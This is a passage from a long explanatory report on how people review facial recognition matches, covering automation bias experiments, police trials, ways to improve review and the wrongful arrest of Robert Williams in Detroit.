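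Towler and colleagues repeated the comparison with a professional proficiency test of 20 pairs. Examiners scored 91% on the same kind of measure, and novices scored 76%. Most of the novices were London police officers with no professional experience of comparing faces, so their score is a fair guide to how an ordinary officer might do with good pictures and no time pressure. "Super-recognisers", people with a rare natural talent for faces, scored 88%. They were much faster than the examiners but leaned towards answering "same person", and many of their errors were confident false matches. The examiners made no such errors in this test, and they answered "inconclusive" nearly 10% of the time, which super-recognisers almost never did.

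Examiners take a long time to reach this accuracy. They reported spending 8.7 hours on the 20 pairs, or about 26 minutes on each. At that pace, the NYPD's 71 searches a day would take about 31 hours of work, assuming one candidate per search. That is full-time work for four people, which a large department could afford. Nobody could spend 26 minutes on each face in a 200-candidate list, or on a man who is walking away from a camera van.

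In another test that Towler and colleagues describe, examiners beat students when they had 30 seconds to look at a pair of faces, but not when they had two seconds. Examiners' skill lies in comparing features one by one, and a live alert may not leave time for that.

Most people who review matches aren't examiners. An examiner's training can last several years, according to *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* (2026). Many agencies don't require any face comparison training for staff who use the software, and few of those staff have had any, according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025). The 801 volunteers are probably a better comparison for these staff than trained examiners are.

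## Does seeing the machine's answer change the reviewer's judgement?

Reviewers, such as police receiving live alerts or border officers supervising passport gates, usually see the software's answer before they form their own. Automation bias is the tendency to accept that answer over one's own judgement or other evidence, which is harmful when the software is wrong. In experiments, people show this bias but also make the opposite mistake of disregarding the software and overruling correct answers.

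### A green label or a red one

Fysh and Bindemann's *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* tested three groups of 30 students at the University of Kent, who compared 210 pairs of faces. A label in the corner of the screen marked each pair "same" in green, "different" in red or "unresolved" in yellow. In the first two groups, 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong and the rest were unresolved. Only 15 of the pairs showed different people, because impostors are rare at a real border. Each pair had a correct label for some students and a wrong one for others, so the difficulty of particular faces can't explain the results.

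The researchers told one group to ignore the labels. They told another that most labels were correct but some weren't, so it was important to check each pair carefully.

| Instruction | Pair shows | Right with correct label | Right with "unresolved" | Right with wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Two people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Ignore the labels | One person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
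| Check carefully | Two people | 70% | 69% | 48% |
| Check carefully | One person | 85% | 74% | 66% |

Students were less accurate when the labels were wrong, even if they were trying to ignore them. Students who were checking the labels, which is closer to what a reviewer does, did even worse. When the pair showed two different people, a correct label raised these students' accuracy by one percentage point compared with the label "unresolved", and a wrong label lowered it by 21 points.

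The third group saw no wrong labels in the first two rounds, and in the first round the screen showed them whether each answer was right. When wrong labels appeared in the last round, these students were 39 points less accurate on mislabelled pairs of different people than on correctly labelled ones. Police who have used good software for months may become similarly trusting. But each student saw only one mislabelled pair of different people in that round, so the figure depends on 30 answers.

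Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested more people on fewer faces. They gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland a paper booklet with 12 difficult pairs, and excluded 33 who failed an easy check with celebrity faces. Some booklets had no labels. In the others, each pair had the label "same person" or "different people", which the booklet attributed to either a computer or a human. Half of the volunteers with labelled booklets saw a given pair marked "same", and the other half saw it marked "different".

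Without labels, volunteers wrongly accepted 19% of the pairs that showed different people. They accepted 25% when the label was "same" and 17% when it was "different". For pairs that showed the same person, they accepted 70% without a label, 72% with "same" and 66% with "different". Overall accuracy barely changed because the labels were right half the time, so they prevented about as many errors as they caused.

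Howard and colleagues found that a "same" label led volunteers to accept less resemblance as a match, though they could still tell the faces apart about as well as they could without labels. Sensitivity (*d′*), which measures how well people tell true pairs from false ones, showed no clear change. It was 1.39 without labels, 1.24 with "same" and 1.38 with "different". If the labels were distracting people from the faces, it should have fallen. The response bias score (*c*) did change, from 0.27 with "different" to 0.05 with "same". The paper's abstract describes the shift as a full step on the seven-point answer scale. That is true in the middle of the scale, but the average shift was 0.39 of a step.

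A human's label swayed volunteers as much as a computer's, even though they were more than twice as likely to distrust other people's ability to identify faces as a computer's. At departments such as the NYPD, other investigators review the first investigator's choice. If they know whom their colleague picked, they may be as biased as someone who has seen the software's answer.

A live police alert works like a "same" label, because the officer sees only the people the software has matched. The imaginary crowd with 17 false alerts and 18 true ones shows roughly what the two experiments would mean in practice. The Kent figures are for the students who checked the labels.

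| Reviewers behave like | False alerts accepted, of 17 | True alerts accepted, of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland volunteers, no label | 3 | 13 |
| Maryland volunteers, "same" label | 4 | 13 |
| Kent students, "unresolved" label | 5 | 13 |
| Kent students, "same" label | 9 | 15 |

Knowing the software's answer would lead to one extra wrong stop based on the Maryland figures and about four based on the Kent figures. The Kent students would also have stopped two more of the people police were looking for.

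### Overruling the right answer

The Maryland labels were no better than chance, so volunteers had nothing to gain by following them. Real software is right most of the time, so a sensible reviewer should do better with it than without it. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) measured the improvement. Across five experiments, 608 members of the British public judged 84 pairs of faces without help and then another 84. For the second set, most of them also saw a line such as "Computer says: same".

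The network behind the simulation had classified all 168 pairs correctly, so the researchers reversed its answer on a few to give people errors to catch. In most of the experiments, they chose the pairs closest to its threshold.

| System's own accuracy | What people knew about its accuracy | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | Exact figure | 75% | 83% |
| 97.6%, with a similarity score | Exact figure | 76% | 87% |
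| 92.9% | Exact figure | 77% | 84% |
| 92.9% | Right on "most" pairs | 74% | 81% |
| 90.5%, wrong on easy pairs | Exact figure | 75% | 83% |
| 90.5%, wrong on hard pairs | Exact figure | 77% | 83% |
| 54.8% | Exact figure | 74% | 74% |
| 54.8% | Right on "most" pairs | 76% | 75% |

People improved by about 7 to 10 points with every accurate system, but on average they never did as well as the system alone. With the best system, most of the shortfall came from people overruling it when it was right. That system made two errors in 84 pairs, while people using it made about 14. Even if they accepted both of its errors, they must have rejected about 12 correct answers.

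People also accepted wrong answers. In the first experiment, when the system wrongly called two different people a match, accuracy fell 15 points from what people had scored without help, though this was based on only two pairs. Carragher and Hancock expected people to catch obvious mistakes, so they built a system that was wrong only on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly without help. Accuracy on those pairs still fell when the system was wrong, and people using it did no better overall than people whose system was wrong on the hardest pairs.

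The system that was right only 55% of the time did not measurably lower people's overall scores, even when they had heard that it was right on "most" pairs. Carragher and Hancock conclude that people don't follow a system uncritically and can partly sense how good it is. They may be right, but the overall score doesn't show whether they are, because people who followed the system to some extent would have gained on the pairs it got right and lost on the pairs it got wrong. Those gains and losses would nearly have cancelled out, as they did in Maryland.

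Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, used a system that judged all 160 pairs of faces correctly. They told 110 Londoners that it had been more than 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. Anyone who copied all its answers would have scored 100%, but nobody did. In the group that also filled in a questionnaire about trust in AI, people with more trust didn't follow the system any more closely. A likelier reason for overruling it than a lack of trust is that people and software disagree about which faces look alike, so a correct match can look wrong to a reviewer. For pairs that showed the same person, the correlation between the software's similarity scores and people's was only about 0.5.

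People defer to the machine more readily when they are unsure. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 Americans saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. After the faces disappeared, participants gave an answer, saw the answer of a system that was 92.3% accurate, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 65% to 79%. The system helped most at two seconds, when people's first answers were least accurate.

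When the system was wrong, participants switched to its answer in 33% of the cases where they had been guessing and in 7% of those where they had felt certain. Relying on the software more when unsure would be reasonable if people knew when they were likely to be wrong, but people in Merino and colleagues' test with blurred images hardly noticed when they were reduced to guessing. A reviewer with a poor shop-camera picture may therefore overrule the software when it is much more accurate than they are.

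Hua and colleagues expected people to accept more of the system's errors when they had less time. People did accept more, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The system made only two errors at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* provides separate evidence that difficulty matters. The algorithm's decisions influenced people more when the faces were masked.

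### Scores and criminal records

A reviewer of a candidate list sees several possible matches, often with a similarity score beside each face and sometimes with personal details. In Stewart and Kukucka's *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (*Behavioral Sciences*, 2025), 149 American adults did two mock searches, each time comparing a surveillance picture from a real criminal investigation with three candidates. The researchers had found the candidates by searching the web for lookalikes, so all three were presumably innocent and the right answer was "none of them".

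In one search, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates "confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated each man's resemblance to the suspect from 1 to 7. Whichever man had the top score got an average rating of 4.2, compared with 3.6 for the middle score and 3.2 for the lowest. But the scores didn't affect whom participants picked. Of the 110 who chose someone, about a third picked the man with the top score, a third the middle and a third the lowest.

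The other search came with random biographical details. One man had convictions for similar crimes, one had served in the Coast Guard, and one had been in prison when the crime happened. Of the 84 people who chose someone, 51% picked the man with the convictions, 23% the Coast Guard veteran, and 26% the prisoner, who couldn't have done it. The convictions had a weaker effect on how similar people thought the faces were. The scores, by contrast, changed how similar the faces looked to people but not whom they chose.

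The two searches differed in more than the type of information, so it is hard to say that a criminal record sways people more than a score. The men were White in the search with scores and Black in the one with biographies, and 69% of the participants were White. People find faces of another race harder to compare, so bias could have had more influence in the search with biographies. All three scores were also high, so participants may have seen little reason to choose between 98 and 84. Participants were also not reading closely. When the researchers later asked which of six statements about the candidates were true, only 14% of participants made fewer than two mistakes. Some may have noticed the word "prison" and missed that being in prison gave the man an alibi.

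Regardless of the information shown with him, 74% of participants picked an innocent man in the search with scores, and 57% did in the search with biographies. None of the lists included the real suspect, so the experiment didn't test whether accurate scores would have helped people find him.

In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) used longer lists, half of which included the right person. They copied the Italian police's search system, which always returns 50 candidates and gives a similarity percentage for each. The 180 participants, none of them experts, studied a face for five seconds and then looked for it in the list. While searching, they could open the face beside any candidate. One group saw the percentages, another didn't, and a third saw them but was told to ignore them, as Italian officers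 sometimes are.

The percentages had no significant effect on accuracy. This is evidence against scores strongly influencing people's judgement, but the experiment had only 20 people in each combination of layout and instructions. When the faces appeared one at a time and the right person was absent, people picked an innocent face from 24% of the lists without percentages, 44% of the lists with them, and 52% when told to ignore the percentages. That pattern wasn't statistically significant either, but a larger experiment should check it.

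### When mistakes are rare

Accurate software creates a further difficulty for reviewers because its errors are rare, and people tend to miss things that seldom turn up. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which some pairs of faces were mismatched, meaning they showed two different people. Participants missed 25% of the mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when only a tenth were.

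In the experiments in *You shall not pass*, people made more errors on whichever kind of face pair was rarer, whether 20% of the pairs showed different people or 20% showed the same person. They seem to learn which answer is usually right and then need less evidence to give it. This can keep their overall accuracy high. If 399 of every 400 travellers are genuine, an officer who accepts everyone is right 99.75% of the time but catches no impostors.

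The errors reviewers are likely to miss therefore depend on their job. Nearly every face on a 200-person candidate list is wrong, so the rarity of correct matches should make a reviewer more likely to reject the right person. At a passport gate nearly everyone is genuine, so the rarity of impostors makes a reviewer more likely to accept one. For live alerts, the effect depends on how often they are false. In the imaginary crowd, about half are false, and an officer would soon learn to be suspicious. In Croydon, with one false alert in six months, an officer could work for weeks without seeing a mistake, and so would have the least practice at rejecting a match and the most reason to expect the next one to be right.

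Mueller and colleagues tested software help under these conditions. Only 16 of their 160 pairs showed different people, and participants knew that about a tenth would. One group saw the software's similarity score for each pair, and another saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups became equally good at telling matching pairs from mismatched ones, but the group that saw only the verdict was more inclined to answer "match". That group's confidence also rose by about the same amount on every pair, including those with borderline scores, whereas people who saw the scores changed their minds less on borderline pairs.

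A further 111 people judged the same pairs without hearing about any software, and they were about as inclined to answer "match" as the group shown the bare verdict. The bare verdict may therefore not have caused that group's bias towards "match". The rarity of different-person pairs may be enough to produce the bias, and seeing the scores seems to have limited it.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, compared common and rare mismatches. Their 78 participants judged three blocks of 40 pairs with help from a system that was wrong on three pairs per block. In one block, 50% of the pairs showed two different people, compared with 10% in another and 5% in the third. Participants were more inclined to answer "match" when mismatches were rare, but their accuracy didn't change significantly.

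That result is only weak evidence against a simple version of the low-prevalence effect. The 5% block contained just two pairs of different people, and the system was wrong about one of them. Each block also used different faces, so one unusually easy or hard pair could have hidden an effect. Kokje and colleagues suggest feedback as another possible reason the result differs from that of Papesh and Goldinger, who told participants after each answer whether they were right. Such feedback may teach people faster that "same" is usually the right answer.

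### Police trials in London and South Wales

Reviewers in the street have more to consider than two pictures. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex watched six of the Metropolitan Police's live trials and analysed 42 matches for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). Police operators rejected 16 matches from the pictures and judged 26 credible enough to act on. Officers lost four of those people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that 14 of those stopped were the wrong person, leaving only eight of the 42 matches verifiably correct.

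The operators rejected more than a third of the matches, so they weren't approving everything. But nearly two-thirds of the people officers stopped were the wrong person. Nobody checked who the people in the 16 rejected matches were. If all 16 matches were false, the operators caught 16 of the 30 false matches whose outcome is known, or 53%. If some were correct, the operators did worse. The untrained volunteers in Edakoth and colleagues' experiment, who saw no verdict from the software, caught 79% of the false matches in the strictest band.

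Automation bias could explain part of that gap, but so could the London operators' poorer pictures and having less time. To isolate the effect of the alert, researchers would have to show the same pictures to other officers who didn't know the software had matched them.

Fussey and Murray also described a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to treat a match as a reason to stop someone. This differs somewhat from misjudging a face. An officer might think two pictures probably show different people and still decide on a stop, because a mistaken stop can be over in minutes while a wanted person who walks away may never be found. An officer who reasons this way needs less resemblance before acting. The burden falls on the person stopped, and reviewing the pictures becomes a step before the real check, which happens face to face. The mistaken stop in Croydon would fit this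 pattern.

Cardiff University researchers Davies, Innes and Dawson put more weight on the officers' own judgement. In *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition* (2018), they suggested calling the technology "assisted" rather than "automated" face recognition, because the software offers a possible match and a police operator decides whether to accept it.

The two accounts can be reconciled, because an operator can make a real decision about each alert even though the software determines whose face gets considered at all. Fussey, Davies and Innes later combined the London and Welsh observations in a *British Journal of Criminology* article (2021). They argued that police discretion affects what the technology can do, and that the technology affects whom officers regard as suspicious.

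### From students to police officers

All the face matching experiments described here that showed people the software's answer used students or other members of the public, so none of them directly measures how much an alert influences a police officer. Someone earning a few pounds for an online task may care less about a mistake than an officer does. Mueller and colleagues think border officials who know the possible consequences of missing an impostor may be less biased towards answering "match", and they call for a test with police and border staff.

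Training might also help. Professional face examiners tend to be more cautious than novices about declaring a match, which should protect them against some wrong suggestions. But Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report finding that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training, and that untrained staff at seven agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

Related work suggests that expertise doesn't make people immune. Dror and colleagues secretly shuffled lists of possible matches from a computer search, then gave them to fingerprint examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and were more likely to declare it a match, whether or not it was. Stewart and Kukucka describe another experiment in which misleading information affected experienced crime scene investigators as much as students. The low-prevalence effect has also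 appeared among professionals who compare faces.

Experience with the software could make officers more trusting. Hua and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which almost half of the people who did not trust a face recognition system at first said afterwards that it had helped them. An officer who uses accurate software every day would probably overrule fewer correct matches than the volunteers did. The Kent students' results after two rounds without errors suggest that the officer would also accept more false ones.

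The experiments may also understate the problem because they let people concentrate on one pair or one list at a time. According to Fysh and Bindemann, one border officer may have to watch up to seven passport gates at once.

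## What makes review catch more errors?

Telling reviewers to be careful isn't enough. The Kent students told to check every pair carefully still accepted many of the software's mistakes. Police forces and border agencies can instead change what reviewers see, combine several judgements, or choose and train reviewers better. They can also raise the software's match threshold so that fewer false matches reach a reviewer.

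### Hiding the software's answer

Stewart and Kukucka recommend that face search software hide similarity scores and biographical details, and shuffle the candidates so that their order doesn't reveal their ranking. Some fingerprint examiners want the same for their own search systems. In a milder version, the reviewer sees the score only after recording a decision and can then change it, but the system logs the change. An auditor could then see how often reviewers reversed a decision after seeing the score, though this wouldn't prevent bias.

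Live alerts are harder to disguise because the officer knows the software sends only pairs it has matched. A force could mix in some pairs the software rejected, but the officer would then have more pictures to check while the person walked away.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people match faces more accurately when they form their own opinion before seeing the software's verdict. The 86 participants judged 40 pairs of faces without help and 40 with the verdict on screen. For another 40, they answered first, and if the verdict contradicted them, they saw it and could change their answer. The software was right on 92.5% of the pairs. When people answered first, their final answers were right on 93.2%, slightly better than the software alone but not significantly better than when they saw the verdict from the start.

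Answering before seeing the software's verdict didn't help people catch its errors. When the software was wrong, people who answered first ended up agreeing with it about 38% of the time, compared with 28% when its verdict was on screen from the start. Those who had disagreed with a wrong verdict mostly stuck to their answer. But in about a quarter of cases, people had already made the same mistake as the software, so its verdict gave them no reason to look again. Each set of 40 pairs contained only three wrong verdicts, so a few unusual pairs could have produced the difference.

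In another of the team's experiments, 80 people could choose when to see the verdict. They asked for it on 27% of the pairs, probably when they were unsure, and then tended to follow it whether it was right or wrong. Their overall accuracy was about the same as when they always saw the verdict.

The case for hiding biographical details from reviewers is stronger than the case for hiding the similarity score. The score is evidence about whether two faces match, so a reviewer who never sees it loses useful information. A criminal record may matter to the investigation, but it has no bearing on how similar two faces are. An alibi matters too, but an investigator can check it after the reviewer has compared the faces.

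### A second opinion

A second reviewer can catch the first one's mistakes, but knowing the first verdict may sway them. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025), Curley, Breese and colleagues showed 195 people short videos of men walking down a corridor, each followed by a photograph. Before two-thirds of the photographs, participants saw a message that a super-recogniser had judged the photograph a match or not a match. The messages were wrong half the time.

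When the photograph showed a different man, participants wrongly accepted it 17% of the time if the supposed expert had rejected it, 21% with no verdict and about 24% if the expert had accepted it. The rise from 21% to 24% wasn't statistically significant. A wrong "no match" from the expert had a clearer effect, lowering acceptance of true matches from 82% to about 76%.

Participants with better face memory seemed no less susceptible. That is weak evidence, because face memory scores didn't predict overall accuracy in this experiment either, and only one participant scored high enough to count as a super-recogniser. Even so, hiding the first verdict takes little effort. *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong* (2026), by the psychologist Ryan Fitzgerald, includes it in a checklist for assessing face recognition cases.

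A police force also has to decide what happens when two reviewers disagree. It could require both to accept a match before anyone acts on it, as the EU's AI Act does for some searches. In the strictest band of the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, untrained reviewers accepted 21% of false matches and 67% of true ones. If two reviewers' errors were independent, the chance of both accepting a pair would be the product of their separate chances:

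False matches: 0.21 × 0.21 ≈ 0.04

True matches: 0.67 × 0.67 ≈ 0.45

The table applies these rates to the imaginary crowd with 17 false alerts and 18 true ones. It also shows a majority vote among three reviewers, again assuming independent errors.

| Rule | False matches accepted | True matches accepted | Wrong stops | Correct stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 21% | 67% | 4 | 12 |
| Two reviewers, both must accept | 4% | 45% | 1 | 8 |
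| Three reviewers, two must accept | 11% | 75% | 2 | 13 |

Compared with using a single reviewer, requiring two reviewers to agree would prevent about three wrong stops, but police would miss four more wanted people. Using the majority decision of three reviewers would reduce both wrong stops and missed wanted people, but it would triple the staff cost.

In practice reviewers' errors aren't independent, because many people misjudge the same pairs of faces. Fysh and Bindemann (2022), in *Understanding face matching*, found a strong link between how similar two faces look and how accurately people judge them. Suppose half of the false matches are close lookalikes, and each reviewer accepts 40% of those but only 2% of the rest. One reviewer would accept 21% of all false matches. Two reviewers would both accept 16% of the lookalikes and almost none of the others, or 8% overall, which is about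 twice the figure for independent errors. If every reviewer accepted the same 21% of false matches, a second reviewer would catch no further errors. Shared errors also mean that requiring both reviewers to accept a match loses fewer true matches, because the reviewers tend to reject the same ones.

Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, measured how much people's answers overlap. They asked 113 Americans to rate the same 80 face pairs three times, on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same". On average, two people's ratings had a correlation of 0.54. Some of this correlation comes from both people being right, so it doesn't directly measure shared errors.

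Averaging the ratings of two people raised overall accuracy from 82% to 85%, and averaging three raised it to 88.5%. Averaging three answers from the same person raised it only to 84%, because people tend to repeat their own mistakes. Averaging two people's answers helps only if they use a rating scale, because two people who answer just "same" or "different" either agree, which adds nothing, or cancel each other out.

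On pairs showing different people, a second person raised accuracy by about five points, from the 75% that individuals averaged over the first two rounds to 80%. The gain was about the same in a repeat of the experiment with a week between rounds. Comparing the 80% with the 78.7% figure for one person gives a smaller gain, but that comparison doesn't account for participants becoming more inclined to answer "same" as the session went on.

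### Averaging a person with the machine

Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, averaged people's ratings with an algorithm's. They used data from 73 people, including 27 forensic examiners and 32 students, who had rated 84 pairs of faces with 30 seconds for each. The researchers rescaled the algorithm's similarity scores to fit the five-point human scale, then took the average:

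combined rating = (person's rating + machine's rescaled score) / 2

The people made their ratings independently, so the machine's answer couldn't bias them.

Averaging a machine's score with a less accurate person's can improve the result if the two make different mistakes. Suppose both rate pairs of faces from 1 (surely different) to 5 (surely the same), and the machine gives two strangers a 3.2. A person who notices that the ears don't match and answers 1 brings the average down to 2.1. If the person is unsure and answers near 3, a machine score close to 1 or 5 has more influence on the result.

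Phillips and colleagues repeated the analysis with 184 people, 20 harder pairs and a newer algorithm. On the accuracy scale, 0.5 is again guessing and 1 is perfect.

| | 84 pairs | 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Machine averaged with every person | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Machine averaged only with people close to it in accuracy | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| Largest gap at which adding a person helped | 0.092 | 0.188 |

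Adding a person helped when their accuracy was close to the machine's. On the first test, people who scored as low as 0.855 could improve on a machine that scored 0.947, but most people who scored below 0.855 made the result worse. When the researchers averaged each person's judgments with the machine's, regardless of skill, about 25% of the pairings did worse than the machine alone, and the worst scored 0.874. On the second test, doing this lowered even the mean score.

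The selective results are probably a little too favorable, because the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on the same people and pairs used to measure them. The largest useful gap also doubled between the two tests, so an agency would have to work out its own. The algorithms date from 2015 and 2017, and current ones are much more accurate on good photographs, so people can add less. Merino and colleagues found that the gap can also be large on blurry pictures.

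Averaging human and machine judgments stops people from overruling the machine when it is right. Some reviewers may not need that protection, since *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that a relatively skilled subgroup gained from working with the software even though they made the final decision. Averaging also takes that decision away from the reviewer. A police force that had promised human review might struggle to explain a stop that its reviewing officer had opposed.

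### Choosing and training reviewers

To improve on the software's results, an agency has to find or train accurate reviewers. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between laboratory scores and performance at work, *Super‐recognizers* estimates that hiring people who score more than one standard deviation above average, roughly the top sixth, would reduce errors from 25% to 17%. A cut-off of two standard deviations would raise accuracy by about 12 percentage points, but only two or three in every hundred applicants would pass.

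Police forces have many officers to choose from. In *Selecting police super-recognisers*, researchers tested more than 1,600 Australian officers and picked 38 with very high scores. On further tests, those selected were 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than ordinary people. Towler and colleagues found that seven super-recognisers scored 76% on a candidate-list test modelled on passport checks, compared with 69% for forensic examiners and 46% for students. The super-recognisers' lead over the examiners could easily be chance, but their lead over the students is too large for that.

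One screening test may not be enough. Curley and colleagues cite research by Bate and colleagues on 30 police officers who had passed a screening as super-recognisers. Only three were consistently more accurate on three difficult face matching tests. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) found in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* that super-recognisers also tend to give very confident answers, while examiners use the whole scale. Super-recognisers' confidence could be a drawback for an agency that averages ratings, because a confident mistake moves the average further than a hesitant one.

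Training could help agencies that can't be so selective. Many already teach staff to compare faces feature by feature, as examiners do. In the experiment in *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy*, people rated the similarity of 11 features before deciding whether two faces matched. They became better at recognising true matches but no better at rejecting false ones, so this method might not prevent any wrong stops.

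A more selective course teaches people to concentrate on ears and on marks such as scars, moles and freckles. Examiners' ratings of these features best predicted whether two faces matched, and novices undervalued them. The course raised novices' accuracy by 6%, almost half of the examiners' advantage over them, according to *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training*. But the method needs pictures sharp enough to show a mole. Carragher and Hancock report that courses lasting hours or days produce modest gains of around 6% or none.

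Practice may help, though the evidence conflicts. Fitzgerald cites figures from Heyer and colleagues showing that professionals who compared more than 50 faces a day had an error rate of 10%, compared with 24% for those who compared ten or fewer. Practice could explain the difference, or better reviewers could be more likely to stay in busy jobs. But the Australian passport officers, who typically reviewed about 60 lists a day, did no better than students. Stewart and Kukucka point out that experience improves accuracy only if people learn whether they were right, and a reviewer who accepts a false match may never find out.

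### Planting false matches

X-ray screeners almost never see a real bomb, so many airports give them that feedback with software that inserts stored images of bombs, guns and knives into the X-rays of passengers' bags. Screeners then see threats more often and learn how well they are doing, and managers can measure how many they catch. At many airports, under EU rules, screeners who catch too few must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the inserted images.

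A face recognition unit could test its reviewers by planting pairs of images that it knows show different people. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding similar-looking people who had died before the crime to candidate lists, because anyone who picks one must be wrong. The system would have to reveal the test as soon as the reviewer answered, so that no officer acted on it. Such tests would be especially useful where real false alerts are rare, as in Croydon, because they would keep officers from expecting every match to be right.

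Reviewers mustn't be able to recognise the tests. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the airport's altered X-rays, they judged about a third to be unrealistic. Some showed a threat that seemed to pass through another object, and others showed one where no terrorist would hide it. They judged 65% of the images of loose items in trays to be unrealistic, but only 8% of the bag images. False matches should be easier to disguise, since both pictures can be genuine photographs. But if the planted pictures were all sharper than the usual shop-camera stills, reviewers would soon notice.

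Measuring one reviewer's accuracy takes a lot of cases. If they wrongly accept about 20% of false matches, the number needed to estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, is

*n* = 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² ≈ 246

With only 50 cases, the margin of error would be about 11 points, so a manager couldn't reliably tell an average reviewer from a much better or worse one. The unit would also have to plant true matches to identify reviewers who reject everything.

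A large unit could plant enough false matches to measure individual reviewers. If the NYPD planted one for every 20 of its 26,000 searches a year, it would have 1,300 results, enough to measure five reviewers separately. In the Croydon pilot, which led to 173 arrests in six months, the 246 planted alerts needed to measure one reviewer would probably have outnumbered the real alerts. A small unit would have to test its officers away from the street, where they would know it was a test, or measure only an average across several forces.

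### Why British police gave up a stricter threshold

A stricter threshold can prevent more errors than a second reviewer. In the earlier calculation with 10 million comparisons, a single reviewer missed about 880 false matches at a threshold of one in 1,000. A second reviewer whose errors were independent of the first's would reduce that to roughly 80. Keeping one reviewer and tightening the threshold to one in 100,000 would leave fewer than 30.

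British police chiefs briefly raised the threshold for face searches of the Police National Database in 2024, after a National Physical Laboratory review found that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The stricter setting greatly reduced the bias, according to documents seen by Wilding and Boffey, but the share of searches that returned a possible match fell by three-quarters. The chiefs reversed the change after forces complained about the lost leads.

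The complaint was reasonable, because a search that returns nothing can leave a serious crime unsolved. But such failures are visible to investigators, whereas nobody notices when an innocent person avoids police questioning. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but how many people they had questioned after a wrong match is unknown. To compare the two harms, the chiefs could have run both settings on solved cases and counted the culprits and innocent people each returned.

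The review by trained officers that the Home Office promised is a weak substitute for a higher threshold, because people find it harder to compare faces of another race. The laboratory later found that at certain settings the software produced false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. At those settings, a white officer would have to catch many more errors among the faces they are worse at judging. Pete Fussey, who had observed the Metropolitan Police's live trials, asked whether the technology was useful only if police accepted racial and gender bias.

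Better software could ease the conflict. The Home Office has bought a new algorithm that it says has no statistically significant bias, and expected to start using it in 2026. If the algorithm also separates true matches from false ones more accurately, a strict threshold will eliminate fewer leads.

### What better review can't fix

Better review can't find wanted people whom the software misses or restore detail that the camera never recorded. If a picture is so blurred that people are guessing, a second reviewer or an extra week of training won't help much, and the unit should refuse to search with the picture.

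Some strangers look almost identical even in good photographs, and larger galleries contain more of these lookalikes. A careful reviewer may see no reason to reject a match between two of them, so police need other evidence to tell them apart.

An eyewitness may not provide independent corroboration of a face match, because the witness may repeat the mistake that the software and the reviewer have already made. A face search finds an innocent man because he looks like the culprit, and Fitzgerald argues that this makes a mistaken identification more likely. An innocent man found through a fingerprint search probably won't look like the culprit, so a witness has a good chance of rejecting him. Draft guidance from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, an international body of face comparison specialists, says police shouldn't use an eyewitness identification as the only corroboration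 for a face match. Detroit's police rules no longer allow an arrest based on that combination alone.

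## When a person acted on a false match, what went wrong and who was held responsible?

In October 2018 a thief took several watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Fifteen months later police arrested Robert Williams for it outside his home, in front of his wife and two daughters, and kept him in jail for about 30 hours. He had nothing to do with the theft. His was the first publicly reported case of a false face match leading to a wrongful arrest, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a summary by the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him.

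His lawyers describe the investigation in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023). The complaint gives only his side, but Detroit's police chief at the time, James Craig, also blamed the detective and called the investigation "clearly sloppy".

### One poor picture, used twice

The shop's footage was badly lit. The thief wore a hat that hid part of his face, and he never looked straight at the camera. Detroit police sent a still to the Michigan State Police, whose search returned Williams's expired driving licence photograph as a possible match. It did not return his current licence photograph. If that photograph was also in the gallery, its absence from the results was a reason to doubt the match, because a search that finds the right person will often find his other pictures too.

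The detective put the current photograph in a lineup with five others and showed it to a security consultant for Shinola. She hadn't been in the shop on the day of the theft and had only watched the same footage. Officers had told her their lead came from face recognition. She looked at the still while she chose, and the detective stood three or four feet behind the colleague running the lineup. Nobody recorded the session or noted how sure she was.

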